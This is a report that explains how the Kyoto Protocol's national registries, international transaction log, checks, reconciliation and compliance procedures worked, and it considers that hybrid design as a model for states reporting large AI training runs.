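# The Kyoto Protocol's national registries and international transaction log as a model for reporting AI training runs

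## Background: emission units, registries and training-run reports

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in December 1997, and it took effect on 16 February 2005. It set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions and allowed those countries to trade parts of their allowances with one another. Each government recorded its side of this trade in an electronic database called a national registry. The United Nations climate secretariat ran the international transaction log ("the log"), a central computer system that checked registries' proposed transactions before the registries could complete them.

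The international transaction log ran from November 2007 to the end of March 2026, so its full period of operation can be studied. If governments agreed to report the largest AI training runs to one another, they would have to decide who collects, keeps and checks the reports. The Kyoto system, in which a common log checked national registries, is one possible model.

### Targets and units

The Protocol grew out of an older treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Each industrialised state that took part had a target relative to its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The targets listed in the UNFCCC secretariat's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* (November 2008) range from a cut of 8 per cent for most European states to a permitted rise of 10 per cent for Iceland. Japan and Canada had to cut emissions by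 6 per cent, while Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had only to stay at their base-year level. The United States had a target of a 7 per cent cut but had declared that it would not ratify the Protocol.

States cannot trade a percentage, so the accounting rules turned each target into a quantity. Decision 13/CMP.1, which UNFCCC published with the other decisions of the Protocol's first governing meeting in 2005, gives the formula for a state's *assigned amount* over the five years from 2008 to 2012:

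assigned amount = base-year emissions × permitted percentage × 5

A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut emissions by 8 per cent would have had an assigned amount of 100 × 0.92 × 5, or 460 million tonnes, for the five-year period. These are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The state calculated the figure itself and a team of experts reviewed it. The secretariat then entered it in a database, after which it stayed fixed for the whole period.

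The state then issued the assigned amount into its own registry as entries, one per tonne. Each entry's serial number combined the commitment period, a two-letter country code, a code for the type of unit and a number unique to that unit. These entries and three other types of unit, also worth one tonne each, were called Kyoto units.

| Unit | What it stood for | Who created it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned amount unit | One tonne of a state's original allowance | The state, in its national registry |
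| Removal unit | One tonne that forests or other managed land took out of the air | The state, in its national registry |
| Emission reduction unit | One tonne that a project in an industrialised country saved or removed ("joint implementation") | The host state, by converting a unit it already held |
| Certified emission reduction | One tonne that a project in a developing country saved ("clean development mechanism") | The UN secretariat, on the instruction of the mechanism's Executive Board |

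Of the two kinds of project credit, only certified emission reductions increased the total number of allowances. A state that hosted a joint implementation project converted one of its existing units into a credit by changing the type code in the serial number and adding a project number. Selling the credit moved that unit to the buyer and left the total unchanged. A certified emission reduction was a new unit from a country with no limit of its own. It raised the quantity that industrialised states could emit between them, so its worth depended on whether the project had really avoided a tonne of emissions. By 19 November 2025, the clean development mechanism had 7,830 registered projects and had produced more than 2,457 million of these credits, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026).

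All four types of unit counted equally towards a target, but they had different rules for carrying unused units into the next period. A state could carry over assigned amount units without limit, emission reduction units and certified emission reductions up to 2.5 per cent of its assigned amount for each type, and no removal units. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025), twenty-four states carried over about 3.9 billion assigned amount units, 172 million emission reduction units and 141 million certified emission reductions.

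### Why trading needed a record

Kyoto units existed only as database entries. When one state sold ten million units to another, the seller's allowance had to fall by ten million and the buyer's had to rise by the same amount. If only the buyer's allowance changed, both states would count the same tonnes, and emissions could exceed what the treaty allowed while every state appeared to be within its limit. Decision 13/CMP.1 therefore required each unit to be held in only one account in one registry at any given time.

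*Registries under the Kyoto Protocol* (2002), a technical paper the UNFCCC secretariat wrote during the planning stage, compared the future registries with banks' deposit systems and with central securities depositories, the databases that have mostly replaced paper certificates as the record of who owns shares and bonds. Governments that answered the secretariat's questionnaire suggested other models, including systems for exchanging value added tax information and for trading sulphur dioxide emissions, milk and manure. Like a securities depository, a Kyoto registry also settled trades by delivering units from the seller's account to the buyer's.

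Some of those accounts belonged to firms, because a government could authorise companies to hold and trade units under its responsibility. This mattered most in Europe, where the EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, used specially designated Kyoto units as its allowances from 2008 to 2012. UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* describes transactions in these allowances as automatically Kyoto transactions too. A power company in one member state that bought allowances from a factory in another therefore moved part of a treaty allowance across a border.

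A government short of cash might also sell units that it would later need to cover its own emissions. To prevent this, the rules required each state to keep a minimum stock, the *commitment period reserve*, equal to 90 per cent of its assigned amount or five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. The state in the example above has 460 million units, and 90 per cent of that is 414 million. If its most recently reviewed annual emissions were 80 million tonnes, five times that is 400 million. The reserve is therefore 400 million units, and the state can sell up to 60 million.

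To show that it had met its target, a state moved units into a retirement account, and the secretariat compared the total with the state's emissions over the period. The emissions figure came from the national inventory of greenhouse gases, which expert teams reviewed each year. Registries tracked permissions to emit and held no independent evidence of actual emissions, so their records could all agree while an inventory was wrong. Any register of AI training runs would have the same weakness, since firms could file consistent reports about runs that they had measured badly or described falsely.

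### The three parts and who ran them

National registries were the first part of the design. The governments of 38 states with targets each set one up and named an organisation to administer it. States could share a computer system if their registries remained distinct within it. Registries had to meet minimum requirements for exchanging data, but governments could otherwise build what suited them. A state that did not want to trade needed only a simple database that could issue and retire units. Of the 24 governments that answered the questionnaire in 2002, about half had not begun work on a registry and about half were in preliminary planning. Only the United Kingdom had a working registry, which it had built for a domestic trading scheme.

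A separate registry handled credits from projects in developing countries, which had no targets and so no duty to keep national registries. The UN secretariat ran this clean development mechanism registry under the authority of the mechanism's Executive Board. The registry issued the credits and forwarded them to national registries. Only project participants had accounts in the mechanism's registry, and they could not trade with one another within it.

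The log was an intermediary between all these databases. It compared each proposed transaction with the treaty's rules, told the registry whether to go ahead, and kept its own record of who held what. It held no units and started no transactions, as the secretariat explained to governments in UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005). The secretariat administered the log and hired information technology companies to develop, host and support it, according to UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log*.

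In the design that states settled on, the international transaction log also relayed every message between registries, and each registry had a single connection, to the log. The secretariat's 2002 sketch had also linked registries directly to one another, and the secretariat expected the number of these links to grow quickly. Among 38 registries there are 703 possible pairs. The final design also allowed for a *supplementary transaction log*, which would run further checks for a regional scheme with extra rules of its own. Only the European Union built one.

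### Mandate and dates

The legal basis was a set of decisions by the treaty's members. The Marrakesh Accords, a package of detailed rules for the Protocol agreed in 2001, required the registries and instructed the secretariat to establish and maintain an "independent" transaction log. Decision 16/CP.10 introduced the word "international" in 2004. It also confirmed the completion of the *data exchange standards*, the technical specification of the messages, checks and response codes that every registry and the log had to use. The version then current was dated 3 November 2004. The decision also required the secretariat, as the log's administrator, to report to the members every year.

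The parent Convention's conference took these decisions because the Protocol was not yet in force. The Protocol's own governing body first met in Montreal at the end of 2005 and adopted the rules again as the Protocol's law. Decision 13/CMP.1 contains the duty to keep a national registry and the secretariat's mandate for the log, and decision 12/CMP.1 endorses 16/CP.10.

The clean development mechanism registry and Japan's national registry made the first live connections to the international transaction log on 14 November 2007. New Zealand and Switzerland connected in early December, Russia the following March and Hungary in July 2008. On 16 October 2008, 25 registries switched over together, 24 belonging to member states of the European Union and one to the Union itself. European firms had been trading under the Union's own log since 2005, so the switch moved an active market onto the UN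 system.

The log stayed in use after the first round of targets. It began to receive units for a second commitment period in April 2013, and states could transfer them to one another until 9 September 2023. In the year to September 2025, 5,031 of its 5,105 transactions were cancellations, which take a unit permanently out of use. Thirty-eight national registries were still connected. In November 2025 the members decided to end the log's operations on 31 March 2026, noting the falling number of transactions and the cost of keeping registries, and asked the secretariat to archive the log's records. The British government's page *Access your UK Kyoto Protocol Registry account* (2021), as last updated, gives 1 April 2026 as the date the United Kingdom's registry closed permanently.

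### Training runs and compute thresholds

A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model. Models like those behind today's chatbots consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training software feeds the model text or other data piece by piece, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that the chips perform.

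There are two common ways to arrive at that number. One starts from the model. In each pass over a token (a word or fragment of a word), every parameter in use takes part in about two operations to produce the output and about four more to work out the adjustment, which gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the running time. Twenty thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that rate, would need about 26 days for the same run.

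A *compute threshold* is a number of operations above which a rule requires a firm to report a training run or the resulting model. Several existing AI laws use one. Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before the run begins, whereas nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. But compute is a rough proxy for capability. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so under a fixed threshold, increasingly capable models go unreported.

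The count also depends on conventions. A firm may train a model in several stages, abandon an attempt and restart it, or use one model to write training data for another, and a rule has to state which of these operations belong to the run. Otherwise, two honest firms could report different totals for identical work. Kyoto's negotiators had a similar problem in deciding how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of methane should count for. They chose one set of conversion factors that every state had to use.

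### The question for AI

Suppose a group of states agreed to report training runs above some threshold. Firms could file reports directly with an international body, which would keep the only register. Or each state could gather the information in its own way and make a declaration to the other states on its firms' behalf, with no shared register.

The Kyoto pattern lies between these two. Here, a *hybrid registry* is one in which national bodies collect and hold the records and a central body checks or compares them. The question is whether firms should report large training runs to national registries that feed a central checker. A government might accept this design more readily than direct filing, because its firms' commercial and security secrets could stay mostly within the country. Other governments might trust it more than a bare declaration.

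It is less clear whether a central log would be useful for training runs, because reports of them do not move between registries as Kyoto units did. When one state sold units to another, both registries recorded the transfer, and the log could check the two entries against each other and against its own record. If a firm trains a model in its home country and reports it there, only one registry has an entry, and other governments may have nothing to compare it with.

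## How a transfer passed from a national registry through the central log

### What each level recorded

Every owner of Kyoto units had an account in a registry. The registry's database contained the owner's identity, the units in the account and the history of transactions in and out of it. The international transaction log had a separate database that recorded each unit's serial number, the registry that held it and the type of account it was in. Account types included holding accounts, for units available for trading, and retirement accounts, for units that a state had counted towards its target.

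Registries sent the log very little about the people behind a transaction. UNFCCC's *Data Exchange Standards for Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2013) list the items a transaction record had to contain, including the transaction number, the units' serial numbers and the two account numbers. The list does not include names or prices.

UNFCCC explained in its 2005 note to governments that the log did not record account identifiers. The log only checked that each account number was above zero and had no more than fifteen digits. If the registry entered the number of the wrong firm's account, the transfer could still pass every central check.

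The log did check some account numbers. When a registry cancelled or retired units, the log compared the receiving account's number with one that the registry had specified for that purpose. By 2013 the log also had a list of governments' own accounts, and it rejected a transaction if the account number and account type did not match the list. By then the standards required transaction records to include account numbers, but they still had no check against a list of firms' accounts.

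The log also needed figures from outside the registries. The secretariat kept a "compilation and accounting" database with each state's assigned amount, its commitment period reserve, its eligibility to trade and the number of removal units it could issue for its forests and other land. Before these figures became official, expert teams reviewed them and the treaty's Compliance Committee settled any disputes. An electronic link then passed each new figure to the log. Similar links supplied data on emission-saving projects, such as the number of credits the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism had approved for each.

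The log needed this reference data to check a registry's proposal against a reviewed figure from elsewhere. Joint implementation, under which industrialised states converted some of their units into project credits, had two procedures. Under "track 2", an international committee supervised the verification of a project, and the log rejected any conversion above the committee's figure. A state that met all the eligibility rules could instead use "track 1" and verify its own projects. UNFCCC acknowledged in the 2005 note that no independent figure existed for track 1 projects, so the log could not check how many units the state converted.

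### Transfers the log did not check

The log assessed each proposal that registries sent to it, as the UNFCCC explains in its short description of the system, but some transfers of Kyoto units never required the log's approval.

The data exchange standards defined nine types of transaction, and the log verified eight of them:

- issuance, which created a unit
- conversion of a unit into a joint implementation credit
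- external transfer, from one registry to another
- cancellation, which took a unit permanently out of use
- retirement, which counted a unit towards a target
- carry-over into the next commitment period
- replacement of temporary forestry credits, which a state had to make good when they expired
- a change to the expiry date of such credits

The ninth type was a transfer between two holding accounts in the same registry. If one Japanese firm sold a thousand units to another and both had accounts in Japan's registry, the registry could record the sale without the log's approval. The secretariat reasoned that the other eight types affected how many units a state could use to meet its target. A sale between two Japanese firms did not change Japan's total.

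In the European Union, the supplementary transaction log did check these internal sales centrally. UNFCCC's 2005 note calls this log the Community Independent Transaction Log, and the 2013 standards also use its later name, the EU Transaction Log. When an EU registry proposed an internal transfer, the international log made a basic check that the units were free for a new transaction, then passed the proposal to the supplementary log, which checked whether it complied with the rules of the EU Emissions Trading System.

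The international log checked each proposal against the treaty's rules and forwarded it to the EU log, which applied the EU's rules, only if at least one of the registries involved belonged to the EU scheme. A transfer from New Zealand to Japan therefore never reached the EU log, while a transfer from New Zealand to Germany had to pass both sets of checks. The standards reserved response codes 7000 to 7999 for the EU's rules, and a registry outside the EU could receive one of these codes when it traded with an EU registry.

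### The messages in a transfer between two registries

Suppose a Swiss firm sold 10,000 units to a German firm. All messages had to pass through a communications hub attached to the log, as UNFCCC's *Data Exchange Standards for Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) had already required at the design stage. Under the 2013 version of the standards, the transfer went through these steps:

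1. The Swiss firm asked its registry to send the units. The registry wrote a proposal with a new transaction number, the serial numbers of the units and the numbers of both accounts. It sent this to the log with the status "proposed".
2. The hub confirmed from an electronic certificate that the message came from the Swiss registry. It acknowledged receipt, normally within 60 seconds, and placed the message in a queue.
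3. The log ran its technical checks and then its checks against the treaty's rules. If the proposal passed, the log marked the 10,000 units as unavailable for any other transaction.
4. Germany belonged to the EU scheme, so the log sent the proposal to the supplementary log, which ran its own checks and returned the result.
5. The log forwarded the proposal to the German registry, which could accept or reject it.
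6. If the German registry accepted, the log changed its own record to show the units in Germany. From this point the log treated the transfer as complete, and the units were free for another transaction.
7. The log instructed the supplementary log to update its records and waited for confirmation.
8. The log instructed both registries to complete the transfer. The Swiss registry removed the units from the seller's account and the German registry added them to the buyer's.
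9. Each registry confirmed that it had finished, and the log closed the transaction.

If the proposal failed one of the log's checks, the log sent the Swiss registry a response code that identified the failed check, and the German registry never received the proposal. The rules required the Swiss registry to terminate the whole transaction, even if only one of many groups of units had caused the failure. The Swiss registry could then correct the problem and submit a new proposal.

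The last few steps came in a different order in the 2005 design. The buyer's registry added the units to the buyer's account as soon as it accepted the proposal. The UNFCCC called this the "point of no return", because the seller's registry then had to complete its side. The buyer's registry sent a confirmation through the log, the seller's registry removed the units and confirmed in turn, and the log updated its own database last.

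Under the older order, both registries showed the same units in their accounts for a time. If the connection failed during that time, the log's database still showed the units with the seller, although the transfer was already final. Under the 2013 order, the log's record changed first and the registries had to update theirs to match. This better fitted the 2003 specification's aim of making the log's data the full and final record of unit holdings and transactions.

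The change was incomplete even in the 2013 standards, whose chapter on comparing records still describes the log as waiting for the initiating registry before it commits a change of ownership. To stay compatible with older registry software, the log also kept sending the seller's registry the old status "accepted" at the end of a successful transfer, although its own record had the status "completed".

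In EU Regulation 389/2013, as the United Kingdom later retained it, the *Common Technical Provisions* also make a transaction final when the log notifies the registry that it has completed the process.

A transfer could also stall because a registry was offline or failed to reply. Once an hour, the log searched for unfinished transactions in which nothing had happened for 24 hours. It cancelled them, released the units and notified the registries with code 8002. The administrators then had to find out why the communication had failed and, if the parties still wanted the transfer, propose it again. Once the log had completed a transfer in its own database, the transfer stood even if a registry was slow to confirm it.

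Transactions within a single registry, such as issuance or retirement, followed the same steps, except that no buyer's registry was involved. Here too, the later design gave the registry less choice. In 2005, a registry could still drop a transaction after receiving the log's approval. Under the 2013 standards, the log recorded the result before it sent its approval, and the registry had to complete the transaction.

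### The checks

The secretariat's 2005 list has 140 checks, 46 of them technical and 94 about the treaty's rules. The log applied them one category at a time and did not go on to the next category if a proposal failed. The table gives examples from each category, with the response code the log sent when a proposal failed.

| Category | Examples (response code) |
|---|---|
| Version and authentication | The log must recognise the sender's electronic certificate (no code); the message must use the current major version of the standards (1031) |
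| Message viability | The log must process the message within 24 hours of its submission (1301) |
| Registry status | The seller's registry must be open for transactions (1503); so must the buyer's (1504) |
| Data integrity | The last serial number in a block must not be lower than the first (2014); an assigned amount unit must not have a project number (2018) |
| Message sequence | A new proposal must have a transaction number that no registry has used before (3001); a registry cannot complete the same transaction twice (3003) |
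| General transaction checks | The registry must hold the units it wants to move (4003); the units must not be part of another transaction (4010); nobody may have cancelled them already (4011) |
| Transaction-specific checks | A state may not issue more units than its assigned amount (5008); the buyer's state must be eligible to trade (5103); the seller's state must keep its reserve (5104) |

The first five categories checked that the log could identify the sender and read the message. A failed certificate check produced no response code because the log could not be sure who had sent the message. Thieves later took advantage of the fact that certificates authenticated only the registry. A certificate showed that a message came from the Swiss registry's computers, but not that the firm whose units were leaving had asked for the transfer.

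The general transaction checks protected buyers from a state or firm that tried to sell the same units twice. Suppose a registry proposed to send one block of units to Norway and, a minute later, to send the same block to Japan. The proposal to Japan would fail with code 4010 while the transfer to Norway was in progress. After that transfer was complete, a new proposal to Japan would fail with code 4003, because the log's database now showed the units in Norway. The seller's registry could not avoid this by altering its records, because the log checked proposals against its own database.

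The transaction-specific checks relied more on the reference data. A state could issue its assigned amount in several stages, and the log kept a running total. If a state with an assigned amount of 500 million tonnes had already issued 480 million units, a proposal to issue another 30 million would fail with code 5008. For a transfer between registries, the log checked whether each state met the six conditions for trading, which a state suspended by the Compliance Committee could not pass.

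The list of checks changed over time. Version 1.1.10 of the standards, dated 24 April 2013, contains several rules about message content that are not in the 2005 list. For example, the blocks of units in a transaction could not overlap, and a transaction could contain no more than 3,000 blocks. The 3,000-block limit already applied on 30 September 2010, and the secretariat noted that it might change with operational experience. From version 1.1.2, published in March 2009, the log still checked the order of messages and recorded any problem for later investigation, but it no longer sent a response code when a message arrived out of order.

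Administrators gained more control over how the log treated a registry. In 2005 a registry could be fully operational, available only for comparing records, or not operating. The 2013 standards have eight settings. Under some of them the log rejected a registry's proposals, and under others it queued them until the registry was ready, so maintenance on a registry no longer had to cause a series of failed transactions.

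Other additions to the log followed changes in the treaty. A state without a target for the second commitment period could not transfer or acquire certified emission reductions (credits from projects in developing countries) valid for that period. The log enforced this rule with code 5112, but still allowed the clean development mechanism registry to forward newly issued credits to such a state.

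The standards also recommended that registries run similar checks on their own proposals before sending them, so that fewer would fail at the log. A registry could check the format of a message and whether an account contained enough units. It was less able to check rules that depended on another state's eligibility, because the log had the official data on that.

### The commitment period reserve

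The commitment period reserve limited how many units a state could transfer out of its registry. The reserve was the lower of 90 per cent of the state's assigned amount and five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions. A state with an assigned amount of 500 million tonnes and annual emissions of 80 million tonnes would have had a reserve of 400 million units, because five times its emissions (400 million) is less than 90 per cent of its assigned amount (450 million).

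If the registry holds 405 million units, a transfer of 3 million to another country leaves 402 million and passes the check. A transfer of 8 million would leave 397 million, so the log rejects it with code 5104. Splitting the sale into smaller transfers does not get around the check, because after a first transfer of 3 million, a second of the same size would leave 399 million and also fail.

The log counted all the units in the registry that were valid for the commitment period and that the state could use for compliance, including units owned by firms. If the government had already sold too many units abroad, a company could therefore be unable to sell its own there. It could still sell them to another firm in the same registry, since that didn't change the national total.

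The second part of the formula allowed states with low emissions to sell more. It gave the lower figure whenever a state's annual emissions were below 90 per cent of its average yearly allowance. In the example, the state has an average allowance of 100 million tonnes a year and emits 80 million. At that rate it needs 400 million units for the five years, and the formula lets it sell the rest.

The reserve limited how far a state could oversell, but it did not guarantee compliance, because a state with higher emissions could eventually need more units than the reserve required it to hold. If the same state emitted 95 million tonnes a year, five times that would be 475 million, while the reserve would be 450 million. The state could sell 50 million of its 500 million units and still pass the check, but it would then have to buy back 25 million to meet its target.

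The log did not apply the reserve check when a state sold joint implementation credits from a track 2 project for the first time, and it kept counting those credits as part of the seller's holdings in later checks. If the state with 405 million units sold 8 million such credits, it would have 397 million units left, but the log would still count 405 million against the reserve of 400 million. The reasoning was that an international committee had overseen the verification of the emission cuts behind these credits, so selling them did not make it harder for the state to meet its target.

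Holdings could also fall below the reserve without any sale abroad. If a review raised the state's annual emissions from 80 million to 83 million tonnes, its reserve would rise from 400 million to 415 million. With 402 million units, it would be 13 million short. The log would then send the registry a notice stating the shortfall and a 30-day deadline. Non-exempt transfers to other registries would fail the check until the state restored its reserve.

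A firm or government could also take a registry below its reserve by cancelling units. The log allowed this, but under the 2013 standards it sent a notice immediately. The state could make up the shortfall by acquiring units or, if it had not yet issued its full assigned amount, by issuing more. The log had to use the registry's total to check whether the shortfall had been made up. It could not link a particular purchase to the notice, because the seller's registry started each transfer and its administrator might not know why the buyer wanted the units.

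By 2013, the fifteen EU states that had agreed to meet their Kyoto targets together also had a joint reserve. A transfer from one of these states to a country outside the group had to leave enough units in the fifteen registries combined, or it failed with code 5111. Transfers within the group did not change the combined total, and the log did not apply the joint check to them.

### Reconciliation

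The log checked proposals, but each registry made the entries in its own database. Software faults, interrupted messages or manual errors could therefore make a registry's records differ from the log's. A routine comparison, called reconciliation, found these differences. The 2003 specification allowed this at most once every 24 hours.

For each comparison, the log and the registry recorded their holdings at an agreed moment. A transfer in progress could produce a false difference, because one system might have made the change before the other. The 2013 standards therefore recommended that registries briefly hold back updates around that moment. The comparison then had up to three stages.

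To reconcile its records with a registry's, the log first compared total holdings by unit type and account type. This comparison involved little data, so it could run often. If the totals matched, the reconciliation normally ended there. If they did not, the log requested the serial numbers behind the totals and identified the blocks of units on which the records disagreed. In the final stage, the registry supplied the transaction history of those blocks, and administrators on both sides used it to find which system had made the error. Someone then had to correct the database by hand, and the log ran a new reconciliation.

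Totals can match even when the records behind them are wrong. If a registry lost one block of 1,000 units and wrongly kept another of the same size, the errors would cancel out. In the 2005 note, the UNFCCC therefore considered it necessary to compare serial numbers regularly, even when the totals agreed.

This comparison could not find every error inside a registry. The international log compared units by type of account and had no record of which firm owned them. If a registry credited the right units to the wrong firm's holding account, both the total and the serial numbers would still match. The European system was more likely to detect such a mistake because EU registries also supplied totals for each individual account. The international log relayed these totals to the supplementary log, which compared them with its own records.

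### When a registry completed a rejected transaction

A registry had to terminate any transaction the log rejected, but the log could not force it to, because national governments controlled the registries' databases and the log could only send messages to the registries. The secretariat planned ahead in case a registry completed a rejected transaction.

The state in the earlier example has 405 million units and a reserve of 400 million. Its registry proposes to send 8 million units abroad, and the log rejects the transfer. If the registry removes the units from the seller's account anyway, its database will show 397 million units while the log's still shows 405 million. The buyer will have received nothing, because the log forwards only approved proposals to the other registry. At the next reconciliation, the totals will differ, the serial numbers will identify the 8 million units, and the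 transaction history will show that the registry completed a transfer the log had rejected.

A state might gain more by creating units than by sending them. Suppose its registry issued 10 million units beyond the state's assigned amount after the log had rejected the proposal. The extra units would exist only in the national database. Any attempt to sell them to another country or retire them would fail with code 4002, which meant that the units did not exist in the log's database. Once reconciliation had identified units as inconsistent, the log also rejected transactions with them under code 4008 until the administrators resolved the difference.

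The log's rejection had less effect inside the country. Outside the EU scheme, firms could exchange units within a registry without the log's approval, so the log could not stop them from trading the extra 10 million among themselves. The 2003 specification required the registry itself to block transactions with the affected units once reconciliation had found an inconsistency, which depended on the cooperation of the same registry that had ignored the original rejection.

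If the administrators could not resolve the difference, it went to the treaty's review process. The log published information on failed checks and inconsistencies and made it available to the expert teams that reviewed each state's accounts every year. A team could refer an unresolved case to the Compliance Committee and propose a correction. If the committee approved it, the secretariat entered the corrected figure in the compilation and accounting database, from which the log took its reference data.

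## What happened when a state broke the rules or stopped paying

The log could reject a transfer automatically, but it took each state's eligibility to trade from the secretariat's compilation and accounting database. A state's entry there changed only after a review that could last more than a year.

### From an annual report to a refused transfer

Each state with a target had to send the secretariat an annual submission by 15 April. It included the greenhouse gas inventory and a report on the national registry and its units. An expert review team examined the submission and put questions to the government. If a breach of a mandatory rule remained, the team recorded a "question of implementation" in its report, and the secretariat forwarded the report to the treaty's Compliance Committee.

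The Committee had two branches. The facilitative branch advised states that were having difficulty. The enforcement branch ruled on emission targets, the accounting and reporting rules behind them, and the right to trade, and it could impose penalties. The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches decided which branch would handle each question.

UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2010) gives the dates of Bulgaria's case. A review team found fault with the submission due in April 2009, and its question reached the Committee on 9 March 2010. The enforcement branch decided on 31 March to proceed, held a hearing on 10 May and issued a preliminary finding two days later. Bulgaria replied in writing, and the branch confirmed the finding on 28 June. The Committee took sixteen weeks, but the final decision came more than fourteen months after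 the submission was due. Until that decision, the problems with Bulgaria's inventory were not grounds for the log to refuse its transfers.

Questions about the right to trade had shorter deadlines than other cases, so this was the quick procedure. Staff shortages slowed the work further. The Committee was concerned about the lack of experts for the reviews, and when the enforcement branch met to rule on Croatia in November 2009, too few members attended to make a decision, so they had to finish the vote electronically.

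The Committee had even less power over some late reports. Monaco's periodic report on its climate policies was due by 1 January 2010. In July the facilitative branch sent a letter expressing concern, and seven weeks later Monaco replied that it planned to submit the report in October or November. The Committee had twice asked the treaty's members what it could do about such delays, and they had not answered.

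### Six suspensions

The table lists six states that lost the right to trade units after rulings by the enforcement branch between 2008 and 2011.

| State | Fault | Suspended | Restored | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Emission inventory system | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | Calculation of the assigned amount | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months |
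| Bulgaria | Emission inventory system | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | Emission inventory system | August 2011 | July 2012 | 10 months |
| Ukraine | Emission inventory system | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Emission inventory system | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |

Five of these suspensions concerned the inventory system, meaning the institutions, laws and methods a state used to estimate its emissions, and none resulted from a fault in a national registry. Lithuania's system failed in estimating emissions and in reporting and archiving the results, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol*. The country also could not prepare the required information on forestry and changes in land use. It submitted a plan in March 2012 and updated reports in June, and the branch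 closed the case on 24 October.

A state with a poor emissions inventory could still have a registry with no faults, but its commitment period reserve could be wrong because one of the two formulas for the reserve used the state's reviewed emissions.

A country could sell many units before it was suspended. Ukraine had sold more than 100 million assigned amount units since 2009, the most of any developed country, according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012). It was suspended for flaws in its estimates of emissions before 2008, so the log had approved all of those sales while the inventory was defective. The suspension applied only to new transfers.

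Croatia disputed the size of its assigned amount, the emissions it was allowed under the Protocol. In 2006 the members of the parent Convention had let it add 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, and Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its assigned amount. The enforcement branch ruled on 26 November 2009 that the Protocol's rules did not permit this. Croatia appealed in January 2010 and refused to submit the corrective plan due on 2 March, although the decision remained in force during the appeal.

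Part of the appeal concerned a possible conflict of interest. An alternate member of the branch had belonged to the European Union's delegation in 2006, when the EU expressed a reservation about applying Croatia's concession to the Protocol. He helped prepare the preliminary finding but did not vote on it, and took no part in the final decision. The UNFCCC notes that Croatia had the relevant information during the proceedings but raised the matter only after the ruling. Croatia withdrew the appeal in 2011, and in February 2012 the branch restored Croatia's right to trade.

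A suspension also affected firms in states that belonged to the EU Emissions Trading System. A Bulgarian or Romanian company could lose access to foreign buyers because of a fault in its government's inventory. When Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* appeared in November 2011, lawyers and traders could expect Romania's ban to last at least six months, and it lasted about ten.

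The branch continued to rule on reporting failures after the first commitment period. According to the Climate Litigation Database, it found against Ukraine again in September 2016, this time over the report that should have shown compliance at the end of the period, and closed the case a year later. In August 2018 it ruled against Monaco over an annual submission.

### The annual assessment of registries

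A milder procedure applied to faults in national registries. From 2009 the log's administrator organised an annual assessment of each registry and sent the results to the expert review team. Assessors examined changes to the registry, the state's tables of units and transactions, and its reports on rejected transactions and on its reserve. They also checked the registry's public website and how the state had dealt with earlier recommendations.

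One part of the assessment checked whether the submission was complete, and another examined its substance. The state could comment on a draft of each. The final versions had to reach the review team at least seven weeks before its review, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2009).

The secretariat wanted the people who ran national registries to assess one another's systems. Only six volunteered in 2009, so the secretariat also used two service providers and an outside consultant. In 2010, 28 took part, but ten assessments had to be reassigned because of schedule conflicts and other duties.

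The 2009 assessment raised over 160 issues, or more than four per submission on average. About 45 per cent concerned information that registries should have made public, and about 25 per cent concerned the reporting of changes to a registry. The remaining 30 per cent included rejected transactions, missing calculations of the reserve and unanswered recommendations. The UNFCCC describes all the issues as resolved.

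Missing public information mattered because the log did not contain account holders' names. The treaty's rules required each registry to publish the name and type of every account, unless these were confidential. Outsiders who wanted to know which firms could hold units therefore depended on the national website, and automatic checks could not supply information missing from it.

Each state reported its holdings and transactions for the previous calendar year in standard electronic tables. The secretariat compared these with the log, which tested the accounts more directly. In 2009, 33 states submitted tables, and all of them matched the log after some formatting corrections. In 2010, 34 states submitted tables. Five used the format incorrectly, and three others reported figures that disagreed with the log. Those three sent corrected tables that matched but did not explain the discrepancies,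 and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2010) lists the cause as unknown.

If a state's table matched the log only after being corrected, the match is weak evidence that the state's registry was sound. The secretariat showed each state how its figures compared with the log's, and in January 2010 it also published the total holdings in every registry, which administrators could use to check their tables before submitting them. A government could therefore copy the log's number into its table without finding the fault in its own system. Reconciliation tested the holdings better because it compared the registry's database directly with the log's.

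States continued to submit tables that did not match the log. In 2015, sixteen submissions for the first commitment period initially disagreed with it, and again all of them matched after correction, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2015). The wider assessment nearly stopped that year because only five states had submitted the inventory reports that assessors needed. In the decisions of that December's meeting, UNFCCC (2015) acknowledged that states could not supply some of the required information while the secretariat's inventory software was not fully working and the accounting rules for the second period were unfinished.

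### Unpaid fees and the departures of Russia and Canada

States paid annual fees for the log, and the administrator could cut off a state that did not pay. Murray reported in *Correction*, on the news site BusinessGreen, that the UN had suspended Russia from the log over unpaid fees.

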